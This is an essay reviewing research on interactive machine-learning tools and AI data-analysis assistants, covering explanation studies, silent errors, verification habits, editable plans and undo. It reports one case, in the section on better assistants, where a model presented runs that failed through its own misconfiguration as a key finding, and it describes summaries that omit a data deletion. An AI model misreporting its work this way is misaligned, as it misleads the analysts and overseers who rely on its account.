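A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience followed. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on how ready for use they thought it was. Across both groups, about two-thirds considered it ready. When participants described the charts, only 5.6% accurately said what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did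 so for a chart of the whole model.

Describing an axis in one's own words is hard, and someone who can't do it may still correctly identify the most important feature. The rearranged charts are a more serious error because they inverted the explanation. People with more machine-learning experience gave lower ratings for readiness, so training could help, but the complaints analyst has less experience than any of them.

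### Whether the extra trust was deserved

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) studied software that builds a model on its own, choosing the features, algorithm and settings. They gave 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots from an IBM product that had built models for approving loans. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. One packet contained the usual accuracy figures and charts. The other added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had created new features.

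With the basic packet, three of the 20 students said they would put one of the models into use, compared with 16 with the fuller packet. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and students' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

Both packets described the same run of the software and gave the same performance figures, so the added pages were no evidence that the models were more accurate. At least 13 students accepted a model with one packet and refused it with the other. This can be reasonable, since someone may refuse to use a model because she has not seen the data behind it, then accept it once she has looked and found nothing wrong. Her trust is then deserved to the extent that she would have spotted a fault had there been one.

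Drozdal and colleagues show that people are more willing to use a model when they are given data charts or a diagram of the software's feature engineering, but there is little reason to think that these additions make people better at choosing a model. The study did not test that, because no packet contained a planted fault. In Kaur and colleagues' study, seven of 11 data scientists missed a fault that was visible in a chart. Drozdal and colleagues' students may also have responded to the presence of a diagram more than to anything they learned from it. The diagram raised trust about as much as the data charts did, and nine of the ten students who saw it would have used a model, yet the students later ranked knowing how the software does feature engineering 25th among 27 kinds of information by importance for trust.

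### Whether interactive explanations help

One participant in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study wanted explanations that could "follow up" on a question, and the researchers proposed interactive tools as a remedy for superficial reading. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this remedy in a preregistered study with 119 machine-learning practitioners. One group had no explanation tools, two had static charts, and two had interactive tools for exploring the model.

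People with static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those with no explanations, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. People who used the interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, found the work more demanding and rated the tools as less usable.

In one example of the questions Kaur and colleagues asked, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and the person has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Changing the passenger's age to 70 does not reverse it, because the passenger is still in first class, but the answer seems right because the charts show that older people were less likely to survive. Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once they find a plausible answer in a chart. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical,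 so an analyst's feeling that an explanation is clear is poor evidence that she understands the model.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the comparison group had no explanations at all. It is not direct evidence against explanatory debugging, because the interactive tools let people explore a fixed model, while EluciDebug lets them change a model and see what happens. Nobody has shown that exploring and steering have the same effect on understanding.

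Experiments with other tools give no more reason to expect that an explanation alone will keep trust in line with performance. In Ha and colleagues' study, the keywords on the map had no detectable effect on over-reliance. In Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 text experiments, people came to rate an unchanging classifier as more accurate even though they saw the words behind its decisions.

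## Language-model assistants that carry out the analysis

When an analyst drags a point or edits a topic, she changes a model whose method the tool's designers chose in advance. With a language-model assistant, she types a request into a spreadsheet, a dashboard or a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), and the assistant plans the steps, writes a program, runs it and returns a chart or a conclusion. Each request produces a new program but does not retrain the language model. In Díaz and colleagues' notation, a slider changes the context *u* of a fixed procedure *f*, while a request to an assistant can replace *f* as well. What she learned from one answer may therefore not apply to the next, even if she types the same request again.

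The program's great advantage over an embedding is that people can read it. It records exactly what happened to the data, and running it again on the same data normally gives the same answer. An analyst with enough time and skill could find every choice the assistant made, but many analysts have neither. An assistant that works through a dozen steps on one instruction can easily meet all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise.

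### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an analyst at a chain of shops asks for average sales by region. Her table, which is invented, has eight sales:

| Region | Sale | Customer's postcode |
|---|---|---|
| North | £10 | Missing |
| North | £20 | Missing |
| North | £60 | Recorded |
| North | £70 | Recorded |
| South | £40 | Recorded |
| South | £50 | Recorded |
| South | £50 | Recorded |
| South | £60 | Recorded |

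The North's average is 160/4 = £40 and the South's is 200/4 = £50, so the South ranks higher. Before calculating anything, the assistant cleans the table with `dropna()`, a common Python command that by default deletes every row with a gap in any column. This removes two northern sales and raises the North's average to 130/2 = £65, while the South's stays at £50, so the ranking reverses.

The question doesn't involve postcodes, but deleting the rows without one matters because, in this shop, those rows are the small cash sales. The program runs without an error message, and the chart is correct for the six remaining rows. *Fail Loudly* (2026) uses the term "silent errors" for plausible but incorrect results with no sign of failure. If the analyst already believed that the North was the stronger region, she has no reason to look further.

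### Where the mismatch starts

Her request was also ambiguous, because it could have meant average sales *per shop*. If the four northern sales come from one shop and the four southern ones from two, those averages are £160 in the North and £100 in the South. The North leads again, this time without any mistake in the data. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, collected real cases of such ambiguity from Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI assistant. When asked how many items bought in November were returned, it counted units, but the goal was to count distinct products. When asked for the cheapest time of day to fly, it compared the lowest fares, but the goal was to compare average fares.

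Gu and colleagues expect such errors to persist with any underlying model, because everyday language is flexible. I think they are about half right. A better model can pick the more likely reading or request clarification, but it can't determine which average the analyst's manager has in mind if the analyst doesn't know.

The deleted rows are an example of an unstated cleaning choice. In another of Gu and colleagues' cases, the assistant listed the five top-rated Nivea products but left out everything filed under "Nivea Men". In a third, it mistook a column that flagged the year 2021 for the hotels' rankings that year. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) finds that current models can identify some problems within a single column but are unreliable when a problem involves several columns, outside knowledge or the structure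 of the table. The sales table has both kinds of problem: any program can detect that two postcodes are missing, but it has to compare three columns to find that the gaps belong to small sales in one region.

Sometimes the assistant adds a step nobody requested. Suppose it joins the sales to a table of promotions, and the £70 sale in the North fell under four of them. That sale now takes up four rows, so the North's average becomes 370/7, or about £53, which again puts it ahead of the South. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* warns that a program can run successfully even if its joins and totals don't match the analysis the person intended. A participant in another study asked her assistant what the command `fillna()` did, and learned that the program was filling gaps in the data with the word "Unknown".

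In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people, all of whom regularly analysed data, work with ChatGPT and a notebook. ChatGPT's replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words interpreting the output, and participants often lost track of the assumptions that had built up. They used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct an assumption the assistant had made.

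Finally, the assistant's summary can hide the mismatch. "I cleaned the data and calculated average sales for each region" is a true description of the program that deleted two rows, but it doesn't mention the deletion, so the analyst loses the easiest opportunity to discover it. The problem is probably worst where the analyst sees no code. According to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), spreadsheet assistants such as SheetCopilot turn an instruction into a series of actions but give people limited means to check the result or follow the reasoning.

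### How analysts check the work

Gu and colleagues asked 22 employees of a large software company to check analyses. They told participants that an intern had asked an AI a question and wasn't sure about the answer. Participants could read the explanation and the code, and could sort and filter every table the program had used, including the intermediate ones. The researchers recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

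In 41 of the 52 cases, people started by reading the assistant's explanation or code. They tended to turn to the data later, once something looked wrong. On 31 occasions someone suspected a problem, and on 17 of these they went on to examine the data. This order works for errors that are visible in the explanation. But an analyst who reads "I calculated average sales for each region" finds nothing wrong, so she may never count the rows.

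A careful check can still miss an error. One participant, checking the count of November returns, looked through the original data by hand and used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The participant accepted the answer because it matched this expectation, but both came from the same misreading, so they were bound to agree. Outside knowledge worked better for another participant, who thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and started to investigate.

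These were favourable conditions. Participants knew that the answer might be wrong, the practice task had contained an error, and checking was all they had to do. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports what 18 visualization practitioners do in their own work:

| Way of checking | Practitioners who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking descriptive statistics | 5 |
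| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check or run tests | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |
| Asking the model to explain | 1 |

The counts are rough, because people may forget to mention some of what they do, but the most common check is looking over the result for anything that seems off. That would not catch the reversed ranking, because £65 and £50 are both reasonable averages. Spot checks would probably fail too if the analyst picked rows from the cleaned table, where every remaining sale is correct. Descriptive statistics would do better. One practitioner compares the minimum, maximum and middle of the result with those of the source data, which here would show that the smallest sale rose from £10 to £40 after cleaning. Counting rows is easier still, and would show that two of the original eight are missing.

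#### People who do not read code

The participants in Gu and colleagues' study had experience of data analysis, and many could program. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales professionals, who work with data but have no professional experience of programming or data science. In the first survey, ten participants judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a made-up television company. They saw a written account of the method and results, but not the code.

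Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants suspicious of the assistant. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, participants did not detect any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. In one task, the assistant had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a flaw that has more to do with marketing than with statistics.

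In a second survey, 18 other professionals saw new analyses, with the text set out in separate steps. For half of the tasks, each of the assistant's decisions came with two alternatives. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem with the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives seemed to hinder people on three tasks, where they were technical and the actual flaws were simple. On four others, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. With nine people per condition, these findings are all tentative.

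Not every miss is a failure to catch an error, because some of the flaws are debatable omissions, such as not adding a variable for the delayed effect of advertising, and two good analysts could disagree about them. The single price is a better test, because the request named a range and the program didn't use it. The assistant, Llama 3.1 70B, is weak by current standards, but that matters little for a study of what people notice. Virk and Liu also corrected any of the assistant's explanations that misdescribed the code, which nobody does for analysts in their ordinary work.

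### Editing the plan

If analysts struggle to check a finished answer, the assistant could show its choices earlier, while they are easy to change. Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two assistants that do this. Stepwise breaks the task into small goals. For each goal, it lists its assumptions and the action that follows from each, lets the analyst edit them, and only then writes and runs the code. Phasewise covers the whole task at once. It lists its assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan, then the code, and the analyst can edit all three. With either assistant, the shop analyst might see a line such as "some postcodes are missing, so drop incomplete rows" and change it to "keep them", but only if the assistant lists that choice.

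Eighteen people who could program in Python and regularly analysed data tried both tools and an ordinary conversational assistant, doing two tasks on each. All three used GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that each contained two problems, such as a table of television dramas in which "Unknown" appears as a genre. In ten trial runs per task on each tool, the assistant never succeeded without help. Participants knew that their job was to find its mistakes.

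In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants declared the task finished while a problem remained. This happened 13 times with the conversational assistant, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise, out of 36 attempts each. Neither this difference nor the difference in completion times was statistically significant. However, participants reported that the two new tools gave them more control and made it easier to step in, correct errors and verify results.

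The error counts trended in the right direction, and a study of 18 people could easily miss a real benefit of that size. But participants' ratings can't establish that benefit, since an analyst can feel in control of a plan that still contains a mistake. One participant felt less need to validate the final result because they had inspected each step, which is reasonable if the inspection was good. Another said that when the assumptions couldn't be edited, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical", which is the best argument for letting analysts change them.

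Editable steps also had side effects like those seen in topic models. If someone changed an early step, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded any later edits. One participant discovered this only after losing an edit, and some avoided changing early steps for fear of losing their work. One person, who knew how a prompt would affect the assistant but couldn't tell what editing an assumption would do, preferred plain conversation.

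#### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar split in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who were given the usual long record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The speed would help someone with many analyses to check, but the added confidence is a concern because the accuracy results did not justify it.

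Making people think about a plan's assumptions may work better than listing them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and reflect before they accept an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People were best at judging whether the plan and draft contained errors when the prompt was about the plan's assumptions. They did next best with both that prompt and a "what if" prompt, worse with no prompt, and worst with the "what if" prompt alone. This suggests that extra reflection helps only when the prompt directs attention to the right place. It is not yet clear whether the result carries over to data analysis, though a hidden assumption about missing values seems at least as easy to ask about as one about an essay's readers.

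How much people rely on an assistant also depends on whether it shows evidence or argues for its answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Some had only the document, some also saw the passages the system had retrieved, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient. The passages lowered reliance on the AI, but the explanation raised it, and this higher reliance went with poorer detection of the AI's errors. According to the paper, people still decide for themselves when a tool only gathers information, whereas an explanation that recommends a verdict encourages them to stop thinking.

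For the shop analyst, the equivalent of a retrieved passage is the two deleted rows, which let her see that both are small northern sales. An explanation would be that the assistant had removed incomplete records to ensure data quality, which sounds like good practice. The comparison is limited because an average combines many rows, and for answers that combined several pieces of information, such as lists and summaries, people were slightly less accurate with either a retrieved passage or an explanation than with the document alone.

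*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes two earlier tools that come close to showing the rows. WaitGPT presents the program as a series of data operations, with the table before and after each one. The user would see the sales table shrink from eight rows to six at the step that caused the error. ColDeco splits a generated formula into helper columns that make unusual cases easier to spot.

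### Whether better assistants leave harder errors

Most of the experiments on people used models that are now old, and current assistants do much more without help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists analysing scientific data and generating plots among the model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, independently tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable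 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

Hong (2026) again found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised work of the quality seen in the October results if it had come from an employee. Such output can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake.

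One mistake from October closely resembles the missing postcodes. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled about the models and seen no sign of a malfunction.

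Some evidence suggests that errors become harder to notice as assistants improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks on which weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would catch only by combining several sources. Analysts need to be vigilant to notice these omissions, whereas an unusable file is obvious.

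*Fail Loudly* compares two data-analysis agents on 1,054 tasks, and its figures support both sides. The older agent, DS-STAR, already checks its plans repeatedly as it works. The newer one, RADAR, adds explicit checks on individual operations while the program runs, so that a bad step stops the analysis and forces a revision.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
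| Silent errors as a share of the two | 83% | 92% |

RADAR made 29% fewer silent errors, so the analyst who uses it is better off. But visible failures fell by 71%, so a larger share of the remaining failures are silent. An analyst who judges an assistant by how often it visibly breaks down would therefore overestimate how much RADAR had improved.

Errors that are harder to catch need not do more harm overall if there are fewer of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gets 20 of 100 analyses wrong and the analyst catches 12, so eight wrong answers reach her reports. If a better assistant gets only five of 100 wrong, at most five reach her reports, even if she stops checking. The better assistant could still do more damage if she used it differently. She might run 200 analyses because it is so convenient, and then ten wrong answers could get through. Or she might give it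 larger questions, where each mistake does more harm.

The evidence that people stop noticing errors as the errors become rarer comes mainly from older research on automation, including Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency. The writing experiment points to the opposite risk. Participants judged the AI's work more accurately when it contained an error than when it did not, so they were often suspicious of work that was fine. An analyst who did the same with a very reliable assistant would waste most of her checking time on false alarms.

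The claim that analysts miss rare errors is easy to confuse with the claim that they miss subtle ones. A study could test the two separately by planting the same kind of error, such as a few deleted rows, in one of every four analyses for some analysts and one of every forty for others. A second comparison would keep the rate fixed and vary only how visible the error is in the final chart. Occasional planted errors might keep analysts alert if rarity is the main problem, but if the main problem is subtlety, analysts need to see the deleted rows.

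## Designs that keep the analyst informed

To catch a mismatch, an analyst needs to know what an edit will do, what it has done, whether she can undo it, whether the result depends on arbitrary settings, and whether she or the tool decides on the next change. Editable plans and explanatory debugging provide some of this information. Researchers have proposed many other designs to provide the rest, but have tested only a few of them.

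### What will this edit do?

An analyst can safely learn the effect of an edit by trying it on a copy of the model, which *Speculative Execution for Guided Visual Analytics* calls a sandbox. The tool computes alternative versions of the model in sandboxes and leaves the working model unchanged until the analyst accepts an alternative. The term "speculative execution" comes from computer processors, which carry out instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed.

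El-Assady, Sperrle and colleagues, in *Visual Analytics for Topic Model Optimization based on User-Steerable Speculative Execution*, built this into a topic model that reads documents one at a time and files each in the most similar branch of a tree. With the complaints, it would work like this:

1. After filing each complaint, the tool recalculates a set of quality measures, such as coherence and average topic size.
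2. If most of the displayed measures fall by more than 5%, or any one of them falls faster and faster, the tool pauses.
3. It copies the tree several times and tries a different repair on each copy. There are six repairs, such as combining the most similar topics or splitting the largest one.
4. It files the next ten complaints in every copy, including one without a repair, to show how each version would develop.
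5. The analyst flips through the copies, which the tool has ranked by measured quality, and picks one.
6. The copy she picks replaces the working model.

The previewed copy itself becomes the new model, so the analyst gets the result she saw. A tool that previewed an edit and then ran it again with Gibbs sampling could give her a different result, because the second run would draw different random numbers.

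To test the method, a topic-modelling expert produced models of a presidential debate and two collections of news texts, with 125 and 100 documents. In some runs the expert chose the repairs, in others the tool always applied its own top suggestion, and in the rest nobody made repairs. Half of the runs started from a list of expected topics. Two experts and two novices then ranked the six models of each collection from best (1) to worst (6).

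| Who chose the repairs | Average rank with expected topics | Average rank without them | Measured improvement with expected topics | Measured improvement without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.00 | 4.17 | 68% | 10% |
| Nobody | 2.75 | 4.42 | 67% | 0% (baseline) |
| The tool | 3.83 | 4.83 | 92% | 15% |

(The paper's summary gives 3.00 for the second row's first figure, but its results for the three collections average 2.75, and only that value makes the six ranks add up to 21, as they must.)

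All four judges ranked the expert's repairs first for every collection when the model had started from expected topics. The tool's choices scored best on the quality measures, but the judges rated them worst. Larger topics raise those scores, which helps explain the disagreement. In one news collection, the automatic repairs increased the average topic size by 550% while coherence fell by 55%. *Speculative Execution for Guided Visual Analytics* gives an example in which the repair with the best score merged a topic about the Middle East with one about baseball. The analyst rejected it and chose to split a topic that had mixed cars with guns.

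These results are good evidence that a person should choose among the repairs, but much weaker evidence for previews, because the expert never edited a model without them. An expert who applied repairs and undid the bad ones might have done as well. Without the list of expected topics, the expert's repairs improved the average rank only from 4.42 to 4.17, so supplying the list mattered more than the repairs did. The previews also cover only the tool's six repairs, so they don't show the analyst the effect of a change she thinks of herself, such as removing "rude" from the delivery topic.

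#### The cost in time

A tool could preview the analyst's own edits in the same way, but she would have to wait for each preview. The fastest average update time in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study was 15 seconds. At that speed, comparing three versions of each of 31 changes would have taken 23 minutes of a half-hour session.

The tool can do some of this work while she is reading, but it has to predict which changes she will want. With ten topics there are 45 possible merges, 10 splits and 10 deletions, and thousands of words she might add or remove. *Speculative Execution for Guided Visual Analytics* suggests computing rough versions first and refining only those the analyst looks at. This saves time on large changes but works poorly for rare words. If the tool tried the edit on a random tenth of the 8,000 complaints, the sample would have a 28% chance of containing none of the 12 that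 mention drones.

Some previews need almost no computing. EluciDebug, for example, counts the messages that contain a newly typed word. With the same count, the complaints analyst would see that "drone" can directly affect only 12 complaints, but would not see any side effects. A sensible compromise would be to show counts for every edit and offer a full preview for splits, merges and retraining.

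### What just changed?

After the edit, the analyst needs to see what changed. El-Assady and colleagues' tool marks the changes on the tree by blurring deleted branches and using different colours for moved, new and removed items. When she points at a moved topic, the tool connects its new position to its old one. The complaints map could similarly draw a faint line from the old position of each complaint that changed group to its new one, and show a summary such as "240 complaints changed topic, 190 of them from delivery to staff".

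The tool also animates each new document, which appears as a box of text, turns into a dot and travels down the tree to its place. The branches the algorithm considers light up in green, darker where the similarity is greater. Six specialists in linguistics, political science and computer science each spent an hour improving a model with the tool. All approved of the animation, and El-Assady and colleagues report that almost all said they understood topic modelling for the first time. This is promising, but nobody checked their understanding, and the debate they worked on had only about 280 contributions. At two seconds each, animating 8,000 complaints would take more than four hours. To save time, people can speed up the animation or skip part of it.

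In 1998, Woods and Sarter set out three requirements for better cockpit displays, which also apply to analysis tools. A display should emphasise transitions, so the analyst needs to see which complaints moved, not only where they are now. It should also show what will happen next, for instance that adding one more label will retrain the model on the whole collection. And it should form a pattern that she can check at a glance, so a diagram of flows between topics would be better than a list of 240 complaints. Woods and Sarter's example of success is the moving map, which shows a crew the current position and the route ahead in one picture. They propose the requirements as goals for new displays and do not test any displays built to meet them.

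They also propose a demanding criterion for observability: a display should help people notice more than they were looking for. The topic-model interface that showed only three words for each unopened topic did poorly by this standard.

#### Changes the edit did not cause

A summary of changes can mislead analysts because it includes random variation. If 240 complaints change topic after an edit, but 180 change when the tool reruns the model without the edit, most of the changes may be random. A tool could run this comparison in the background and report both numbers.

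El-Assady and colleagues use a deterministic algorithm, which always builds the same tree from the same documents in the same order, so any difference between two copies must come from the repair and not from chance. The tree may still depend on the order in which the documents arrive, though, and that order can be as arbitrary as a random seed.

#### Holding the map still

Changes are easier to see if everything else stays in place. Some of the movement on a map is meaningless, because a projection can come out rotated or mirrored without any change in the distances between points. Rotating or flipping the new map to match the old one removes this movement and keeps those distances the same.

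Other movement carries information. Designers can reduce it by adding a penalty for moving a point away from its old position. For a single complaint on a line, at position 0 before the edit and with its best new position at 10, the tool would choose the *y* that minimises

$$(y - 10)^2 + \lambda\,(y - 0)^2$$

The first term measures how badly the position fits the new model, and the second measures how far the complaint has moved. The solution is *y* = 10/(1 + λ). The complaint moves to 10 with no penalty (λ = 0), to 5 with λ = 1, and to 2 with λ = 4. If the delivery complaints are near 0 and the refund complaints near 10, a strong penalty leaves this complaint among the delivery complaints even though the model now classifies it as a refund case. The map stays stable, but it gives the analyst a wrong idea of the model.

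Colour can resolve part of this conflict. The tool can keep the complaint near its old position, outline it in the colour of its new group, and let the analyst switch to the map drawn without the penalty. The outline shows clearly that a complaint has changed group, but it can't show that two complaints in the same group have become less alike.

It is also unclear how much a better change display would improve an analyst's judgement, since the redesigned display for overseeing computer-using agents did not make people meaningfully more accurate. Researchers testing a change display should therefore ask people what changed and check their answers against the actual changes in the model, as well as asking whether they liked the display.

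### What happened to my request?

A change display shows nothing when an edit has no visible effect. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining why the model could not follow a request. If the complaints analyst tries to add "drone" but a setting made before she started has excluded the word, the tool could write, "'Drone' occurs in 12 complaints. This model leaves out words found in fewer than 80." She would learn that the tool had registered her request and which setting to change.

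As an alternative, Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest "superficial adherence", where the tool changes only the displayed words. This would probably make people feel heard, but it is a poor substitute for the explanation, because if the change isn't labelled, the analyst is unlikely to notice that the displayed words don't match the model.

An explanation is also better than forcing the model to follow the analyst's instructions, because that can turn a mistaken hunch into a topic. El-Assady and colleagues instead treat the analyst's list of expected topics as a weak hint. Suppose she expects a topic about customs charges. If the complaints contain one, the hint helps the tool find it. If they don't, the tool lists "customs charges" among the expected topics it has not found, so she learns that her hunch was mistaken.

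The weak hint has a drawback when the analyst is right about something rare. Twelve complaints about drones may matter a great deal to a regulator, even though they are too few to form a topic. The tool should let the analyst collect them in her own folder, separate from the model's topics. She can then report that 12 people complained about drones without implying that the model found a topic.

### Can I go back?

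Analysts can experiment with little risk if undo restores the earlier model exactly. To do this, the tool has to save the model's state before each edit and reload it when the analyst undoes the edit. Applying the opposite edit is not enough, because merging the two halves of a split topic may not bring back the original if the model has updated since the split.

Saving the state of a topic model takes little space. If the average complaint has 60 words, the state consists mainly of 480,000 topic assignments, or about half a megabyte, so the tool could save a version after every edit, even in a long session. A tool like *Perspectives*, which retrains the model behind its embeddings, would have to save much larger files.

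Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study used undo 58 times, or for about 2% of nearly 3,000 changes. They reversed 10% of topic deletions and 8% of splits, but never the creation of a topic. Undo may be useful even when it is rarely used, because people may try bolder edits when they know they can reverse them. But the low rate does show that undo is a limited safeguard, since an analyst reverses only the changes she has noticed and disliked.

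The analyst may also notice a mistake only after making more edits. If the mistake was five edits ago, going back removes the four good edits that followed. The tool could reload the old version and reapply those four, but each would now act on a different model and might have a different effect. A safer design keeps both versions as separate branches and lets her compare them.

A history of steps helps the analyst find the right place to return to. El-Assady and colleagues' tool has a timeline beneath the curves of the quality measures, with icons for new topics, manual moves and repairs. She could use it to see that coherence began to fall just after she moved a group of complaints. But the timeline only recorded steps, and specialists who tried the tool asked for a way to jump back and change earlier decisions.

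*The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* recommends version histories, side-by-side comparison and checkpoints before major automated changes. It bases this advice on experimental differences in how much ownership and agency people felt. These differences are a good reason to offer the features to artists, but they don't show whether a version history helps an analyst find a mistake.

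#### Locking finished topics

Smith-Renner and colleagues also propose letting people lock parts of a model that should not change, as one participant in the 2018 study had requested. But if the analyst locks eight of ten topics and then removes "rude" from the ninth, every occurrence of the word in that topic has to move to the tenth, whether or not it belongs there. Locks move side effects to the unlocked topics and may make them worse there. Smith-Renner and colleagues have not tested the idea. A tool that offers locks should at least show how much the unlocked topics have changed as a result.

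### Would another reasonable choice give the same answer?

Previews and undo help the analyst compare models she has thought of, but her finding may also depend on choices she never considered, such as the list of stop words or the random seed. In a sensitivity check, the analysis is rerun with other defensible choices to see which results stay the same.

Crisan and Correll describe TopicCheck, a tool that does this for repeated runs of a topic model. It draws a grid with a column for each run and a row for each set of closely matching topics. A gap means that the run produced no such topic. With invented numbers of complaints, the analyst's grid might look like this:

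| Topic | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed deliveries | 900 | 1,180 | 915 | 1,160 | 890 |
| Unpaid refunds | 1,150 | 1,470 | 1,140 | 1,490 | 1,165 |
| Rude staff | 620 | – | 610 | – | 615 |

Failed deliveries appear in every run, so she can safely report that they are a theme. Their share of complaints is less certain, since it varies from 11% to 15%. Complaints about rude staff form their own topic in only three of the five runs and are split between deliveries and refunds in the other two. She can conclude only that this model does not reliably separate these complaints, not that rude staff are a minor problem. She could count these complaints by hand.

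Crisan and Correll want tools to try different ways of preparing and modelling the data as well as different random seeds, an approach called multiverse analysis. For example, three stop-word lists, three limits for rare words, three numbers of topics and five seeds make 135 runs. At a minute each, the runs would take two and a quarter hours, so the analyst could finish them in an afternoon. If the limits for rare words were 5, 20 and 80 complaints, she would also discover that "drone" stays in the vocabulary only at a limit of 5.

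Crisan and Correll base these proposals on their simulation of edits and have not tested them with analysts. They also recommend that tools show how the text was prepared and warn people before an edit with a large impact. Such a warning needs a measure of impact that matches what people consider important, and Crisan and Correll say their own score has yet to be validated against people's judgments.

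Someone also has to decide which choices are reasonable. Including extremes, such as removing every word found in fewer than 10% of the documents, would make almost any finding look fragile. Varying only the random seed would make many findings look more robust than they are. A theme that appears in all 135 runs may still be an artefact of something the runs have in common.

#### Comparing models or shopping for one

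Seeing many models also gives the analyst more chances to pick the one she likes. El-Assady and Sevastjanova's *Progressive Learning of Topic Modeling Parameters* describes a tool that shows two competing topic models side by side and matches their topics. Users judge how well documents fit their topics, and the tool adjusts its settings until they endorse the topics. In a two-stage study, topic quality improved on two independent measures.

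This is a sound way to tune a model but a poor way to check a finding, because the process ends when the analyst is satisfied. If she believes that couriers are getting ruder, she may keep adjusting until the model's output supports that belief. In *Visual Analytics*, a report from a research meeting, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2018) say that one goal of machine guidance is to test how stable and sensitive findings are. They also warn that having more ways to improve a model can lead people to pursue patterns that are only noise. To check a finding, the tool should fix the set of runs in advance and report the result for all of them, for example that rude staff formed a separate topic in 81 of 135 runs.

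### Who acts next?

*Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018) argues for a balance in which the software proposes and the person decides, rather than the software applying the best option without asking. Its example for data cleaning is Wrangler. When the analyst selects something in a table, such as an empty cell, Wrangler predicts which operations she may want, previews their effects and waits for her to pick one. With the shop's sales table, the suggestions might include "delete rows with a missing postcode" and "leave the postcode blank", and the preview could mark the two rows that the first option would delete.

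Suggestions can widen an analyst's view. People see local details well, but often lack an overview and give too much weight to what is in front of them. Voyager, a charting tool, suggests charts related to the one on the screen. Heer reports that people using it saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as with existing tools, and interacted with more than twice as many. One participant praised the suggestions but worried, "I start thinking less." The counts measure how much people explored, not whether their conclusions were right, and someone who looks at more combinations will also come across more coincidences.

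Requiring approval protects the analyst only if she considers each suggestion before approving it. One computer scientist in El-Assady and colleagues' study said at first that he would trust the system's recommendations more than his own intuition. As he learned how the model made its decisions, he grew more sceptical and started comparing the repairs with what he knew about the debate. This is encouraging, but the session lasted two hours and researchers were watching him. An analyst who is tired and has already approved dozens of suggestions may be less careful.

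Woods and Sarter add that people need to be able to do more than accept or reject a suggestion. They criticise systems that offer only fully automatic and fully manual modes, because a person who disagrees has to take over the whole problem. The analyst should be able to correct part of a suggestion, for instance by accepting a split of the staff topic but keeping all complaints about telephone staff together. Woods and Sarter recommend supporting both detailed instructions and general corrections, and admit that this is difficult to design.

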